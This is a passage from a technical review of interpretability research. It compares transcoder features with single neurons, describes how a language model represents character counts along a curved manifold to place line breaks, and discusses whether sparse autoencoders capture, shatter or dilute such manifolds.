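A neuron feature has an obvious counterpart in the model. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for evidence that the other features also correspond to something in it, first by comparing Jacobians. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the neuron features alone matched the layer's Jacobian as well as the full transcoder did, with a cosine similarity of about 0.3. The other features alone scored about 0.05. In later layers, an equal number of the layer's own strongest neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders.

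This test favors neuron features because copying a neuron reproduces one term of the layer's Jacobian. A feature for a concept that the model spreads over many neurons would match less well, even if the model used the concept. Shabalin and Piotrowski reply that a feature capturing any specific structure in the layer should still improve the match somewhat. The other features, as a group, added almost nothing to the match.

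As a separate test, the researchers trained pairs of Top-k transcoders on the same layer, changing only the random seed. They counted a feature as recurring if the other transcoder had a feature whose encoder and decoder vectors each had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the original's.

| Dictionary width | Recurring features | Neuron features | Both | Recurring features that match neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
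| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 | 78% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 10,200 | 9,600 | 74% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 | 67% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 | 62% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 | 48% |

Nearly all neuron features recur, and they make up most of the recurring features at most widths. Making the dictionary about 30 times as wide only slightly more than doubled the number of recurring features, so another training run would not find most of the features added at large widths. The million-feature dictionary has about 22,000 recurring features. Fewer than half of them match a neuron, so it is partly a coincidence that their number is close to the layer's 20,480 signed units.

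The result was different with a JumpReLU transcoder instead of a Top-k one. Of its 262,000 features, about 67,000 were recurring, and only about 13,000 of those could be neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain the other 54,000. These features are the study's strongest evidence that a transcoder can consistently find something besides single neurons, and they are hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that only neuron features have a stable counterpart in the layer.

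Features in the Top-k transcoders may vary between seeds because training barely moves many of them. The encoders of features that matched neurons turned almost perpendicular to their random starting directions. The encoders of other features still had a median cosine of 0.48 with theirs, and some had hardly moved. In the one JumpReLU run with a saved starting point, most features that were ever active had turned far from their starting directions, whether or not they matched neurons.

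A researcher can change how closely the features match neurons by choosing where training starts. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started every encoder near a neuron's reading direction, the share of encoders with a cosine above 0.5 to some neuron after training rose from 11% to 92%. In one such comparison, starting near neurons made the reconstruction slightly worse but brought the model's predictions slightly closer to the original. Two dictionaries can therefore do about equally well while dividing the layer differently, so a low error is weak evidence that a particular division is right.

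Good reconstruction doesn't require copying the neurons either. The researchers trained gated MLPs to imitate a layer of Gemma 3 4B. An MLP with as many neurons as the original reproduced 73% of them by the 0.7 criterion, while one with an eighth as many reproduced under 1% but left only 15% of the variance unexplained. Some original neurons had no close match in the smaller layers but could still be predicted from several of the new neurons together. A transcoder might likewise represent what a neuron does without having a feature that resembles it.

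### What the other features add

Transcoders are clearly better at reconstructing a layer's output than the network's own neurons. On Gemma 3 4B, using only the strongest neurons gave a larger squared error than always predicting the layer's average output. Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained one matrix to correct the combined output of these neurons. With this correction, the model's predictions were closer to the original model's than they were with transcoders, although the reconstruction error was still much higher. They conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct is irrelevant to the model's behavior. The comparison somewhat favors the neurons, because the correction was trained partly on the model's predictions.

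Transcoders have a clearer advantage on narrow concepts. The researchers took 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security" and "public health", and found the single feature and the single neuron in the first six layers that best detected each pair. They then checked whether the text that activated each one most strongly contained the pair. In Gemma 3 4B, it did for 75.6% of the pairs with Gemma Scope features and for none with neurons. A classifier using eight neurons detected the pairs almost perfectly, so the information was present in the neurons, but no single neuron was specific to a pair.

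How often a transcoder learns such a feature depends heavily on how it is trained. For Qwen 3 4B, the rate was 21.7% with a Matryoshka transcoder and 2.6% with a plain Top-k transcoder, although both detected the pairs about equally well. A feature for "public health" is easier to interpret than eight neurons, but this result doesn't establish that the model treats the pair as a unit.

A transcoder can also clarify a neuron with several meanings. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word *красное* ("red"), three neurons in layer 22 are active. One responds to "red" but also to "transparent", another to color words in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "red", "ted" and "teddy". A Top-k transcoder had features whose strongest examples all contained "red". The decoder of one was close to a weighted sum of four neurons' writing directions:

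0.68 × (red or transparent) + 0.38 × (colors) + two smaller terms

The cosine between the decoder and this sum was 0.85, compared with 0.73 for the first neuron alone. The second term makes sense because color words distinguish "red" from "transparent". The Gemma Scope transcoder did not separate the two meanings, and its copy of the first neuron had both. Shabalin and Piotrowski call the case preliminary evidence that transcoders can resolve real polysemanticity.

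To see whether this works more generally, they built a transcoder that assigns 16 features to each signed unit and lets them be active only when that unit is. Its unexplained variance was 22.1%, compared with 19.5% for an ordinary transcoder, so dividing neurons this way reduces accuracy only slightly. A language model could distinguish texts for two features of the same neuron 92% of the time. It did about as well (93%) with groups from k-means, a simple clustering method applied to the activations of the other neurons, so finding such groups may not require a transcoder.

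### Splitting, absorption and larger models

Shabalin and Piotrowski report that feature splitting and absorption do not appear in their transcoders by default. They counted how many features correspond to each neuron and found a median of two, one for each sign, with only occasional duplicates. Chanin and colleagues, however, found absorption in every sparse autoencoder they tested, and Ye and colleagues measured a small amount in a transcoder for Gemma 2 2B. These results seem to conflict, but a concept such as "starts with S" can be divided among many features even when a neuron is not, so Shabalin and Piotrowski's count doesn't rule out the kind of absorption that Chanin and colleagues described.

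The detailed training experiments mostly concern layer 22 of one model, and the Jacobian test covers only small changes to the input. All 13 public transcoders are for dense models with at most 27 billion parameters. Many newer models use a *mixture of experts*, where each layer has many small MLPs and a router chooses a few for each token. Such a layer can have far more neurons than a dense one. A layer in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 131,584, about half the number of features in a typical transcoder. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, the best single neurons from the routed experts passed the word-pair check 20.1% of the time, about as often as the features of the Matryoshka transcoder for Qwen 3 4B. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore advise against using transcoders with fewer than four features per neuron, which in practice rules out most transcoders for mixture-of-experts models.

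## How a model counts characters along a curve

Neurons and features both divide a computation into many small pieces, but for some quantities, researchers can describe the same computation with a few curves. For addition, the two kinds of description came mainly from different models, which made them hard to compare. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives both kinds for how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to end a line of text.

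Source code, old emails and court rulings often have lines of limited length, so a model that predicts such text must also predict the line breaks. A person can see when a line is nearly full, but the model receives only a list of tokens, without their character counts.

In one prompt, no line is longer than 50 characters, and the unfinished last line is "element with atomic number 13, also called". That line has 42 characters, which leaves room for 8 more. The next word, "aluminum", needs 9 with the space before it, so the model should start a new line. If the atomic number is changed to 50, the next word is "tin", which fits.

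Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from a varied collection of prose and inserted new ones so that no line exceeded a chosen width. They used 28 widths, from 15 to 150 characters. At every width, the model predicted the breaks correctly with high probability by the third line.

### Ten features and one curve

The *character count* is the number of characters since the last line break. In a dictionary of 10 million features, Gurnee and colleagues found ten whose activity clearly depends on this count, all early in the model. At the word "called", for example, features for counts of about 35 to 55 and 45 to 65 were both active. Each feature's activation rises and then falls as the line gets longer, and at most counts two features are active. The ranges are wider at higher counts. The researchers compare these features to place cells, neurons in animal brains that are active when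 the animal is in a particular place.

For the other description, which doesn't need a dictionary, the researchers averaged the residual stream over all tokens with the same count. This gave 150 vectors, one for each count from 1 to 150. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance among them. In this six-dimensional subspace, the vectors follow a twisting curve that looks like a helix in the first three dimensions. Researchers call such a curve a *feature manifold*, meaning a low-dimensional set of points on which a model represents a continuous quantity.

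The two descriptions agree closely. When the researchers rebuilt the activations from the ten features alone, the averages followed nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near the features' writing directions. The features *tile* the curve, which means each covers one stretch of it. As the count rises from 45 to 55, one feature weakens and the next strengthens, so their combined output moves gradually from one feature's direction towards the other's.

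A linear probe also predicted the count accurately (R² = 0.985), but this doesn't show that the model stores the count along a single straight direction. A linear probe can recover a steadily rising quantity from a helix too.

### Why the curve ripples

A straight line would be a poor way to store 150 counts. Neighboring counts have to be far enough apart to be distinguishable despite noise, so the vector for 150 would have to be far longer than the vector for 1. The rescaling at each layer would also remove most of the information in a vector's length. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction instead would take up 150 dimensions.

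The curve is a compromise. Ideally, each count's vector would resemble those of its close neighbors and be perpendicular to all the others. With only a few dimensions available, the best approximation keeps the strongest waves in this pattern of similarities and drops the rest. As a simplified example, suppose the counts go around a circle and the count at angle θ has the five-dimensional vector

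(1, √2 cos θ, √2 sin θ, √2 cos 2θ, √2 sin 2θ) / √5

The cosine similarity of two counts separated by an angle Δ is then

(1 + 2 cos Δ + 2 cos 2Δ) / 5

The table compares this with an ordinary circle in two dimensions.

| Angle between two counts | 0° | 36° | 72° | 108° | 144° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity on a plain circle | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.31 | −0.31 | −0.81 | −1.00 |
| Similarity in five dimensions | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.00 | −0.25 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

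The extra dimensions make nearby counts easier to tell apart. But as counts get farther apart, their similarity swings below zero and back above it instead of staying at zero. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern *ringing* and found it in the average activations, the probes and the features' writing directions. It appears as ripples in the curve. They also simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, each attracted to its nearest neighbors and repelled by the rest, and the points settled into a similar shape.

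The ripples are closely related to the Fourier components that models use for numbers. Although Fourier components don't account for the widening ranges, they explained at most 10% less of the variance in Claude's curve than the same number of principal components did.

### From the count to the line break

Each step of the computation has a version in features and a version in geometry.

| Step | In features | In geometry |
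|---|---|---|
| Counting | Features for token lengths activate features for ranges of the count | Attention heads write vectors that add up to a point on the curve |
| Sensing the end of the line | Features for the count and for the line width activate features for the characters remaining | Attention heads rotate the count curve to line it up with the width curve |
| Deciding whether the word fits | Features for the characters remaining and for the next word activate a feature that promotes a line break | A plane separates words that fit from words that don't |

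Gurnee and colleagues found that attention affects the character count about four times as much as the MLP layers do. In principle, a single attention head could count by attending to the last line break and shifting a small share of its attention to each token that follows. If each token contributes a vector proportional to its length in characters, the head's output grows as the line gets longer.

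Each attention head handles part of the range. For about the first four tokens of a line, one head attends only to the line break and promotes counts of 5 to 20. After about eight tokens, all its attention has moved to recent tokens, so it promotes a count near 40. It lowers this estimate if the recent tokens are short and raises it if they are long. Other heads shift their attention at different points in the line. The output of each head in the first layer lies almost on a straight line, and only the sum of these outputs is curved. Five of these heads together predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97.

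The features describe this step incompletely, because some common tokens activate none of the features for token length. Gurnee and colleagues suspect absorption, in which features for those particular tokens carry the length information instead.

The model stores the width of a line on a second curve, at the line break that ends it. To sense the end of the current line, it has to compare this width with the count. An attention head makes such comparisons by applying one matrix to the current token's vector and another to each earlier token's vector. It attends most to the tokens for which the dot product of the results is largest. If both curves were plain circles, with the number n at the angle wn, a head could rotate the count i forwards by ε steps before comparing it with the width k. The dot product would be

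cos(w(i + ε − k))

This is largest when k − i = ε. A head with ε = 8 would attend strongly to the previous line break whenever 8 characters remained, whatever the width of the text. If the count and width were stored on straight lines instead, the head could only multiply them. At a count of 42, the product would be larger for a width of 80 than for a width of 50, even though 38 characters would remain rather than 8.

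Claude has heads that behave in this way. In the residual stream, the directions for counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After one such *boundary head* applies its matrices, the similarity is close to 1 for widths slightly larger than the count. A randomly chosen head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern. A single boundary head leaves some cases ambiguous. For example, one responds about equally with 5 and with 17 characters remaining. The model uses around three at a time, with different rotations, and their combined output distinguishes all the distances that matter.

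In terms of features, this comparison is a list of connections. One of the strongest on the aluminum prompt linked character counts of 35 to 50 with previous lines of 40 to 60 characters. Every other pair of ranges has its own connection, although a single rotation explains them all.

Finally, the model compares the characters remaining with the length of the next word. Late in the model, these two quantities lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat plane can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. If the model added the quantities along one direction, 8 characters remaining and 4 needed would give the same total as 4 remaining and 8 needed. Gurnee and colleagues took the plane from average activations and tested it on real text, where it predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91. Some of the errors come from the model's wrong guesses about the next word.

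The most influential feature in the attribution graph for the aluminum prompt is also active only when the next word is too long for the line. Its two strongest inputs are a "say aluminum" feature and a feature for the approaching end of the line. Other features suppress the line break when the next word only just fits.

### Changing the count

To test whether the model uses the curve, the researchers removed the count subspace from the activations at one early layer. The prediction loss rose substantially only where the next token was a line break. As a control, they also removed a random subspace of the same size. In another test, on the aluminum prompt, they replaced the average activation for a count of 42 with the average for other counts, at the last two tokens and in three neighboring layers. Changing only the six dimensions of the subspace was enough to make the model break the line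 or continue it. Changing the number of characters remaining had a similar effect.

These experiments show that the model uses the subspace, but they don't support the curve description over the feature description, because both refer to the same six dimensions.

Some of the attention heads that attend to the previous line break also attend to the string "@@", which marks the start of a section in files that list changes to code. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt, without changing the length of the line, drew these heads' attention away from the line break, and the model no longer predicted a new line. Gurnee and colleagues compare this to a visual illusion. They then tried 180 pairs of characters. Most reduced the probability of a line break only moderately from its original 0.79. The few that reduced it more were mostly code symbols and delimiters, and pairs that diverted more of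 the heads' attention tended to have larger effects. Inserting "@@" also made the model misjudge which of two lines was shorter when it was asked directly.

### The complexity tax

Gurnee and colleagues think the features and their connections may well be a true description of the computation, but they object that the features "shatter the model into many pieces". A researcher who stops there has an understanding that is correct but needlessly complicated, which they call a *complexity tax*. In Olah's terms, the description lacks simplicity rather than faithfulness.

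However, the geometric description takes researchers a lot of time, and it requires a known variable. They can average the activations for each count only because they can count the characters. No one knows how to do the same for most concepts in a language model, and the study relies on features alone for the steps that choose the word "aluminum".

The researchers also needed the features to find the curves. They first tried probing and patching without a dictionary and made little progress. They hadn't distinguished the count from the line width, and they hadn't expected the model to store the width only at line breaks. The attribution graph showed them which quantities to look for. Even then, they couldn't work out each feature's role by reading examples of text, because dozens of features seemed vaguely related to line breaks. The roles became clear only on the artificially wrapped text.

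Dictionaries of three sizes contained features with very similar ranges of counts, so a larger dictionary didn't divide the curve into shorter stretches. Some features did split in another way. Three covered counts of roughly 20 to 45, but one was active in lines of any width, another mainly in wide lines and the third mainly near the end of a line. A curve that depends only on the count averages over these differences. *Boundary Detection for High-Dimensional Point Clouds* (2026) treats the same representation in Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.1-8B as a two-dimensional surface, with position in the line along one dimension and line width along the other.

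The study also leaves parts of the behavior unexplained, including how the model infers the line width from several earlier lines and how it handles words of more than one token.

### Counting in other models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated the analysis on publicly available models, using text wrapped at 150 characters. GPT-2 XL predicted 19.7% of the line breaks, while the much smaller Pythia-410M predicted 63.8%, perhaps because their training texts differed. In the models that predicted line breaks well, three principal components usually captured 94% to 98% of the variance between counts. Sparse autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 9B had features with hill-shaped responses, and the subspace these features span contained nearly the whole curve. Automatically generated descriptions of the features often didn't mention their connection to position.

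The curves made about one full turn every 155 characters, close to the line width. T-Tech tested only one width, so this period may partly reflect the range of counts in the data rather than a fixed property of the models.

Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, used the curve to improve where Llama-3.1-8B places line breaks. The model initially missed the correct position by 13.5 characters on average. Training it to bring its early activations closer to an ideal helix, without training it on line breaks, reduced the error to 7.3 characters. Ordinary training on line breaks instead reduced it to 4.6. These results support the idea that the curve matters for the task, but copying just the improved helix into the original model only reduced the error to 12.9, so most of the benefit must have come from changes outside the helix.

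The curve also seems to form when it becomes useful. In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari trained a small model on line breaks and found that the curve appeared fairly abruptly, as the model began to predict line breaks accurately. Removing the count subspace had no effect before then but did increasing damage afterwards.

Models use similar comparisons to count down to other endpoints. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) describes three attention heads in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that respond more strongly as the model nears the end of a sentence with a required number of words. The same heads track the ends of DNA sequences and random strings when earlier examples in the prompt have a fixed length. One curve represents the current position and another represents the target length. The two curves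 line up where the numbers match, much as in Claude's boundary heads.

The evidence is more mixed for other ordered quantities. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) examined Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-4B. The table shows how many principal components it takes to capture 90% of the variance between the average activations for different values.

| Quantity | Components needed |
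|---|---|
| Depth of nested brackets | 1 |
| Column of a table | 1 |
| Indentation of Python code | 2–3 in most layers |
| Row of a table | 1–4, depending on the model |
| Size of a number, in powers of ten | 4–5, with no clear order |

Bassi and Tomar conclude that simple curves appear when a model can read the quantity more or less directly from the current token. Their result for brackets is weaker than it looks, because in Gemma 2 2B the averages for depths 2 to 10 pointed in almost the same direction and only depth 0 differed clearly. The single component may therefore mainly separate "no brackets" from "some brackets". Probes for bracket depth were right on at most 57% of new tokens, compared with at least 99% of the tokens used to train them. Bassi and Tomar also tested whether their subspaces mattered to a probe, but did not test whether the models used them to predict text.

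### Single neurons along the curve

At least some of the tiling is present in the network before anyone trains a dictionary, so it isn't only a result of the dictionary having to cover a curve with separate pieces. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked in Gemma 3 4B for neurons with the same hill-shaped responses as the features, using passages from *Pride and Prejudice* wrapped at widths from 30 to 80 characters. In layer 20, they picked out the eight transcoder features with the clearest peaks at particular positions in a line. Seven of them each followed the response curve of a single neuron, although one of the seven didn't match its neuron's weights.

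The match was less common among a broader set of features. Using a looser definition of a peak, Shabalin and Piotrowski found 142 position features across all layers, of which only 27 were neuron features. This definition included many features without a sharp peak, so the true share of neuron features among those that track position is uncertain.

It is also unclear how much these neurons contribute to the count. In Gemma 3 4B, the smooth spiral appears only around layers 18 to 22, but the position subspace affects the output more in the first few layers. In Claude, the curve forms almost at once, and attention builds most of it. The neurons in layer 20 may therefore respond to a count that earlier parts of the model computed.

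## Whether sparse autoencoders recover curved structure

When researchers have no known variable to average over, such as the character count, they rely on a dictionary to find what a model represents. Each feature in a dictionary writes along one straight direction, so it isn't obvious how a sparse autoencoder will handle a concept that the model represents along a curve.

### Circles for days and months

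Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) raised this problem in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, where they asked when a representation with several dimensions is more than a collection of one-dimensional ones. They call a representation *reducible* if rotating and shifting it can split it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might split into independent parts, and dog breeds into parts that are never active together. A circle doesn't split in either way, because its horizontal coordinate narrows the vertical one down to two values, so the two aren't independent, and both are nonzero almost everywhere, so they are usually active together.

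Engels and colleagues expected a sparse autoencoder to cover a curved shape with many features that point in similar directions. They therefore grouped features by the cosine similarity of their writing directions, kept only one group active at a time, and looked at the shape of the reconstructions. Among 1,000 groups for GPT-2 small, one arranged the days of the week in order around a circle, another the months, and a third the years of the 20th century. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months. Each circle's radius varied with how strongly its group was active, so the full shape was closer to a cone. Engels and colleagues found few other groups they could interpret.

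Engels and colleagues then tested whether Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use their circular representations of days and months to answer questions such as "Two days from Monday is". They moved the starting day to another point on its circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. The models therefore seem to get the starting day from the circle. They don't necessarily do the addition on the circle, and Llama-3.1-8B doesn't do so for months. Engels and colleagues concluded that single features may be the wrong units for describing such a computation.

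### Sums of points on manifolds

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied the problem more generally. They keep the sum from the linear representation hypothesis but replace each scaled direction in it with a point on a feature manifold:

x = m_1 + m_2 + … + m_s

Here each m is a point on a different manifold, and only a few of the model's many manifolds contribute to any one activation. Each manifold is a smooth shape within a small flat subspace. Its *intrinsic dimension* is the number of coordinates needed to specify a position on it, and its *embedding dimension* is the dimension of the subspace. A circle has intrinsic dimension 1 and embedding dimension 2, while the surface of a sphere has intrinsic dimension 2 and embedding dimension 3. A concept with a single direction is the special case in which the manifold is a straight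 ray.

Bhalla and colleagues treat this as a working assumption. To support it, they show that layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B represents colors, temperatures, ages and years along smooth, often curved shapes. When they gradually moved an activation from the average for one temperature to the average for another, the model's output also shifted gradually among words such as "freezing", "chilly" and "warm".

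### Covering a circle with straight directions

Suppose a model represents a concept as a point on a circle of radius 1, and a dictionary has three features whose writing directions are 120 degrees apart. If up to two features may be active at once, the dictionary can rebuild every point exactly. A point on one of the directions needs only that feature, with an activation of 1. A point halfway between two directions needs both features, each with an activation of 1, because two vectors of length 1 that are 120 degrees apart add up to a vector of length 1.

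If only one feature may be active, it can reproduce only points on its own line. With n evenly spaced directions, the farthest any point can be from the nearest direction is an angle of π/n, which gives an error of

sin(π/n)

An L1 penalty also favors more directions. It allows two active features but penalizes their total activation. With n directions, that total averages (n/π) tan(π/n) over the circle, which decreases as n grows.

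| Number of directions | Worst error with one active feature | Average total activation with two |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.87 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 0.38 | 1.05 |
| 80 | 0.04 | 1.0005 |

Under either rule, the loss falls as the features become more numerous and narrower, although there is only one concept to describe. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) saw this in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, where they trained L1-penalized ReLU autoencoders on points from a circle. The loss kept falling slightly until the dictionary had dozens of features, each active on a short arc.

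Straight structure doesn't have this effect. When Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 features on points that formed a cross in two dimensions, only four features were ever active, one for each arm.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a dictionary can represent a manifold. In *capture*, a small fixed group of features, no more than the manifold has embedding dimensions, reconstructs every point. The other two are forms of tiling. In *shattering*, features cover stretches of the manifold that hardly overlap, so moving along it switches one feature off and the next one on. In *dilution*, several overlapping features are active at every point, and the set of active features changes gradually along the manifold. Dilution uses many more features in total than capture would require.

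A sparse autoencoder's dictionary provably captures a manifold under four conditions. The manifold must lie in a flat k-dimensional subspace, and exactly k of the dictionary's directions must span that subspace. The absolute cosine similarity between any two directions in the dictionary must be below 1/(2k − 1), and the reconstruction error must be small. An ideal procedure for choosing activations will then rebuild the whole manifold from those k features, with an error about as large as the reconstruction error.

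The theorem doesn't establish that training will produce such a dictionary. For a circle, k is 2, so the cosine between any two directions must be below 1/3 in absolute value. Eight evenly spaced directions fail this condition, since neighbors have a cosine of 0.71. The ideal procedure can also use negative activations, which a standard autoencoder doesn't allow. Without them, a circle needs at least three directions, and the three in the example have cosines of −0.5, so they fail the condition too.

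To see what training does, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial data from 48 known manifolds, six versions of each of eight shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. They placed the manifolds in a 128-dimensional space and made each data point a sum of points from four of them. They then trained Top-k autoencoders with 512 features, allowing between 3 and 25 to be active at a time.

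Capture was measured by how well a handful of features could rebuild each manifold's contribution. The result was best with about four active features. With fewer, unrelated manifolds shared features, and with more, the dictionary moved toward dilution. Even the best setting can't have captured the manifolds fully, because the eight shapes have an average embedding dimension of 2.6, and rebuilding four of them exactly would usually take about ten active features.

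### Five kinds of autoencoder on Llama

Bhalla and colleagues then trained five kinds of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B: ReLU with an L1 penalty, JumpReLU, Top-k, a Top-k variant that applies its limit on active features across a batch of tokens, and Matryoshka. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 features, and the analysis covered only dictionaries that explained more than 85% of the variance in the activations.

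For each known manifold, one study selected features one at a time, choosing those that explained the most variance, and measured how well the selected features reconstructed the manifold. If the dictionary had captured the manifold, the reconstruction would have stopped improving once the number of features reached the embedding dimension. On average, it kept improving well beyond that point. The study concludes that current autoencoders dilute manifolds, spreading them across more features than the embedding dimension requires.

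Most individual features reconstructed only a small part of the curve. For the days of the week, different features dominated near different days. For years, most dictionaries had some features for the last digit, which were active every ten years, and others for the decade. The last-digit features cover separate stretches of the curve, so tiling describes this case only loosely.

### Preserved shapes and readable features

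A dictionary may preserve a shape that isn't visible in its individual features. Bhalla and colleagues point out that an accurate reconstruction must contain the geometry of the original activations in some form. This holds for a particular manifold only if the dictionary reconstructs that manifold well. A dictionary that explains 85% of the total variance could still completely miss a curve that accounts for 1% of it. For the manifolds they examined, adding features to the reconstruction gradually filled in the whole shape.

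Different autoencoders also agreed on these shapes. Bhalla and colleagues found that the autoencoders' writing directions were only weakly similar, but their activations on points from one manifold matched closely. Similarly, Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features occupy much the same subspaces in every training run.

A dictionary can capture the shape even if no one can read it from individual features. In the dictionary with three directions, each feature is active over two thirds of the circle. An activation of 1 could mean that the position is on the feature's own direction or 60 degrees to either side, and only the other features can settle which. With 80 directions and one active at a time, the active feature gives the position to within 2.25 degrees, but nothing in that feature suggests that the concept is circular.

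Shattering makes positions easy to read but hides the overall shape, while capture represents the shape compactly but hides positions. Dilution has neither advantage, and Bhalla and colleagues consider it the real problem for interpretability.

Curved representations may also explain why changing a single feature often has weak or erratic effects. If a point lies on a circle of radius 1, adding a vector of length 1 at right angles to the radius there moves the point off the circle, to a distance of about 1.41 from the center. Moving to another point on the circle would require lowering some features while raising others.

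### Regrouping the features

If the dictionary contains the pieces of a manifold, we may be able to find out which ones belong together. Engels and colleagues grouped features by the similarity of their writing directions, but this can fail because features that capture a manifold may be perpendicular to one another, and features that tile distant parts of it needn't point in similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues therefore look at which features are active together.

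Ordinary correlations are misleading here. Suppose a feature for snow and a feature for heating bills are both often active along with a third feature for cold weather. The two are correlated even if neither has any direct connection with the other. To separate direct from indirect connections, Bhalla and colleagues use the *Ising model*, which comes from the physics of magnets. Let s_i be 1 if feature i is active and −1 if it isn't. The model gives each pattern of activity a probability proportional to

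exp(Σ J_ij s_i s_j + Σ h_i s_i)

where the first sum runs over pairs of features. The number h_i accounts for how often feature i is active in general. The *coupling* J_ij measures how strongly features i and j favor or exclude each other when the state of all the others is known. If snow and heating bills are unrelated once we know whether the cold-weather feature is active, their coupling is zero.

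The signs of the couplings between features indicate how the dictionary represents a manifold. The couplings are mostly positive within a group of features that captures the manifold, because those features are active together. Under shattering they are mostly negative, because when one feature is active the others are not. Under dilution they are mixed. The method groups features with strong couplings of either sign, then checks whether each group's activations have only a few large principal components.

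Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of similarity on nine features, three each for colors, days and temperature. Ising couplings and a simpler measure, the probability that one feature is active given that another is, separated the three concepts most clearly. Similarity of writing directions didn't separate them. The test was small, though, and similarity of writing directions did find the circles in GPT-2.

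The couplings among all 32,768 features in a dictionary recovered groups for temperature, colors and political bias without any labels. They also revealed a previously undescribed group that tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific texts.

Even so, Bhalla and colleagues call the method "a workaround, not a solution". A feature that responds to parts of several manifolds mixes the couplings, and the groups can only be as good as the tiling they start from. This problem is worst under dilution, because mixed couplings don't form clear groups. An autoencoder that learned groups of directions from the start would avoid it. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) report that such designs explained 93–97% of the variance of each manifold in an artificial test, compared with 53% for a Top-k autoencoder.

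### Whether one manifold can use up a dictionary

Since a circle can always accommodate another feature, a wide dictionary might spend most of its features on a few common curves and miss rarer concepts. Michaud and colleagues studied this risk by treating training as a way of dividing a fixed number of features among a model's concepts. They assume that the i-th most common concept occurs with a frequency proportional to

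i^−(1+α)

and that n features reduce the loss on a concept in proportion to

n^−β

A large α means that frequency falls quickly from one concept to the next. A small β means that the loss on a concept falls slowly, so that it pays to keep adding features to it. The lowest total loss then gives concept i a share of the dictionary proportional to

i^−γ, with γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β)

If β is larger than α, the number of concepts with at least one feature grows in proportion to the dictionary's width. If β is smaller than α, γ is above 1, and the most common concepts keep a fixed share of the features however wide the dictionary becomes. With N features, the number of concepts covered grows only as

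N^((1+β)/(1+α))

For example, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.05 the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times as wide covers only five times as many concepts. The most common concept takes up about a third of the features. Even a single manifold can greatly reduce the number of concepts covered. In one simulation with α = 0.5, the most common concept was a manifold with β far below 0.5, and every other concept needed only one feature. A dictionary of 100 million features covered only 3 million concepts.

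No one knows the values of α and β for a real model. Michaud and colleagues note that, under speculative assumptions, the scaling laws for language models imply an α between 0.07 and 0.34. To estimate β, they trained autoencoders on the surfaces of spheres of various dimensions. With six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 features. With these values, manifolds would take up most of a wide dictionary.

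The result changed when the points' distance from the center also varied, between 0.5 and 2. The loss then stopped improving at about two features per dimension, one for each direction along each axis, or four features for a circle. The circles in GPT-2 vary in radius, so this case may be more realistic, and Michaud and colleagues consider it probably the strongest argument against the danger.

Dorrell's theory doesn't predict this plateau, because in an ideal dictionary narrower features would keep lowering the L1 penalty even when the distance varies. The encoder may cause the difference. A ReLU feature is active when the point's component along its reading direction exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 0.9, the feature is active within 26 degrees of that direction at a distance of 1, within 63 degrees at a distance of 2, and nowhere at a distance of 0.5. It therefore can't respond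 to the same narrow arc at every distance.

A Top-k autoencoder keeps only the k features with the largest activations. If the features have no offsets, moving a point straight outwards from the origin doesn't change which activations are largest, so the features might tile a cone after all. Michaud and colleagues reported this test only for ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders.

They also looked for signs of heavy tiling in published dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. On a plain circle, more than about 26 evenly spaced features would bring the cosine between neighbors above 0.97. Some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 features with such a close neighbor, a tiny fraction of the total. In the one dictionary they examined in detail, these features were never active in 250 million tokens, so they weren't helping to tile anything.

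This makes it unlikely that a simple circle took up a large part of those dictionaries. A manifold that ripples through many dimensions could hold more features without placing them so close together, and Michaud and colleagues don't know how ripples affect the result. But the character-count features covered similar ranges in dictionaries of three sizes, so at least one rippled curve doesn't take up ever more features as the dictionary grows.

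### Reconstruction error and curvature

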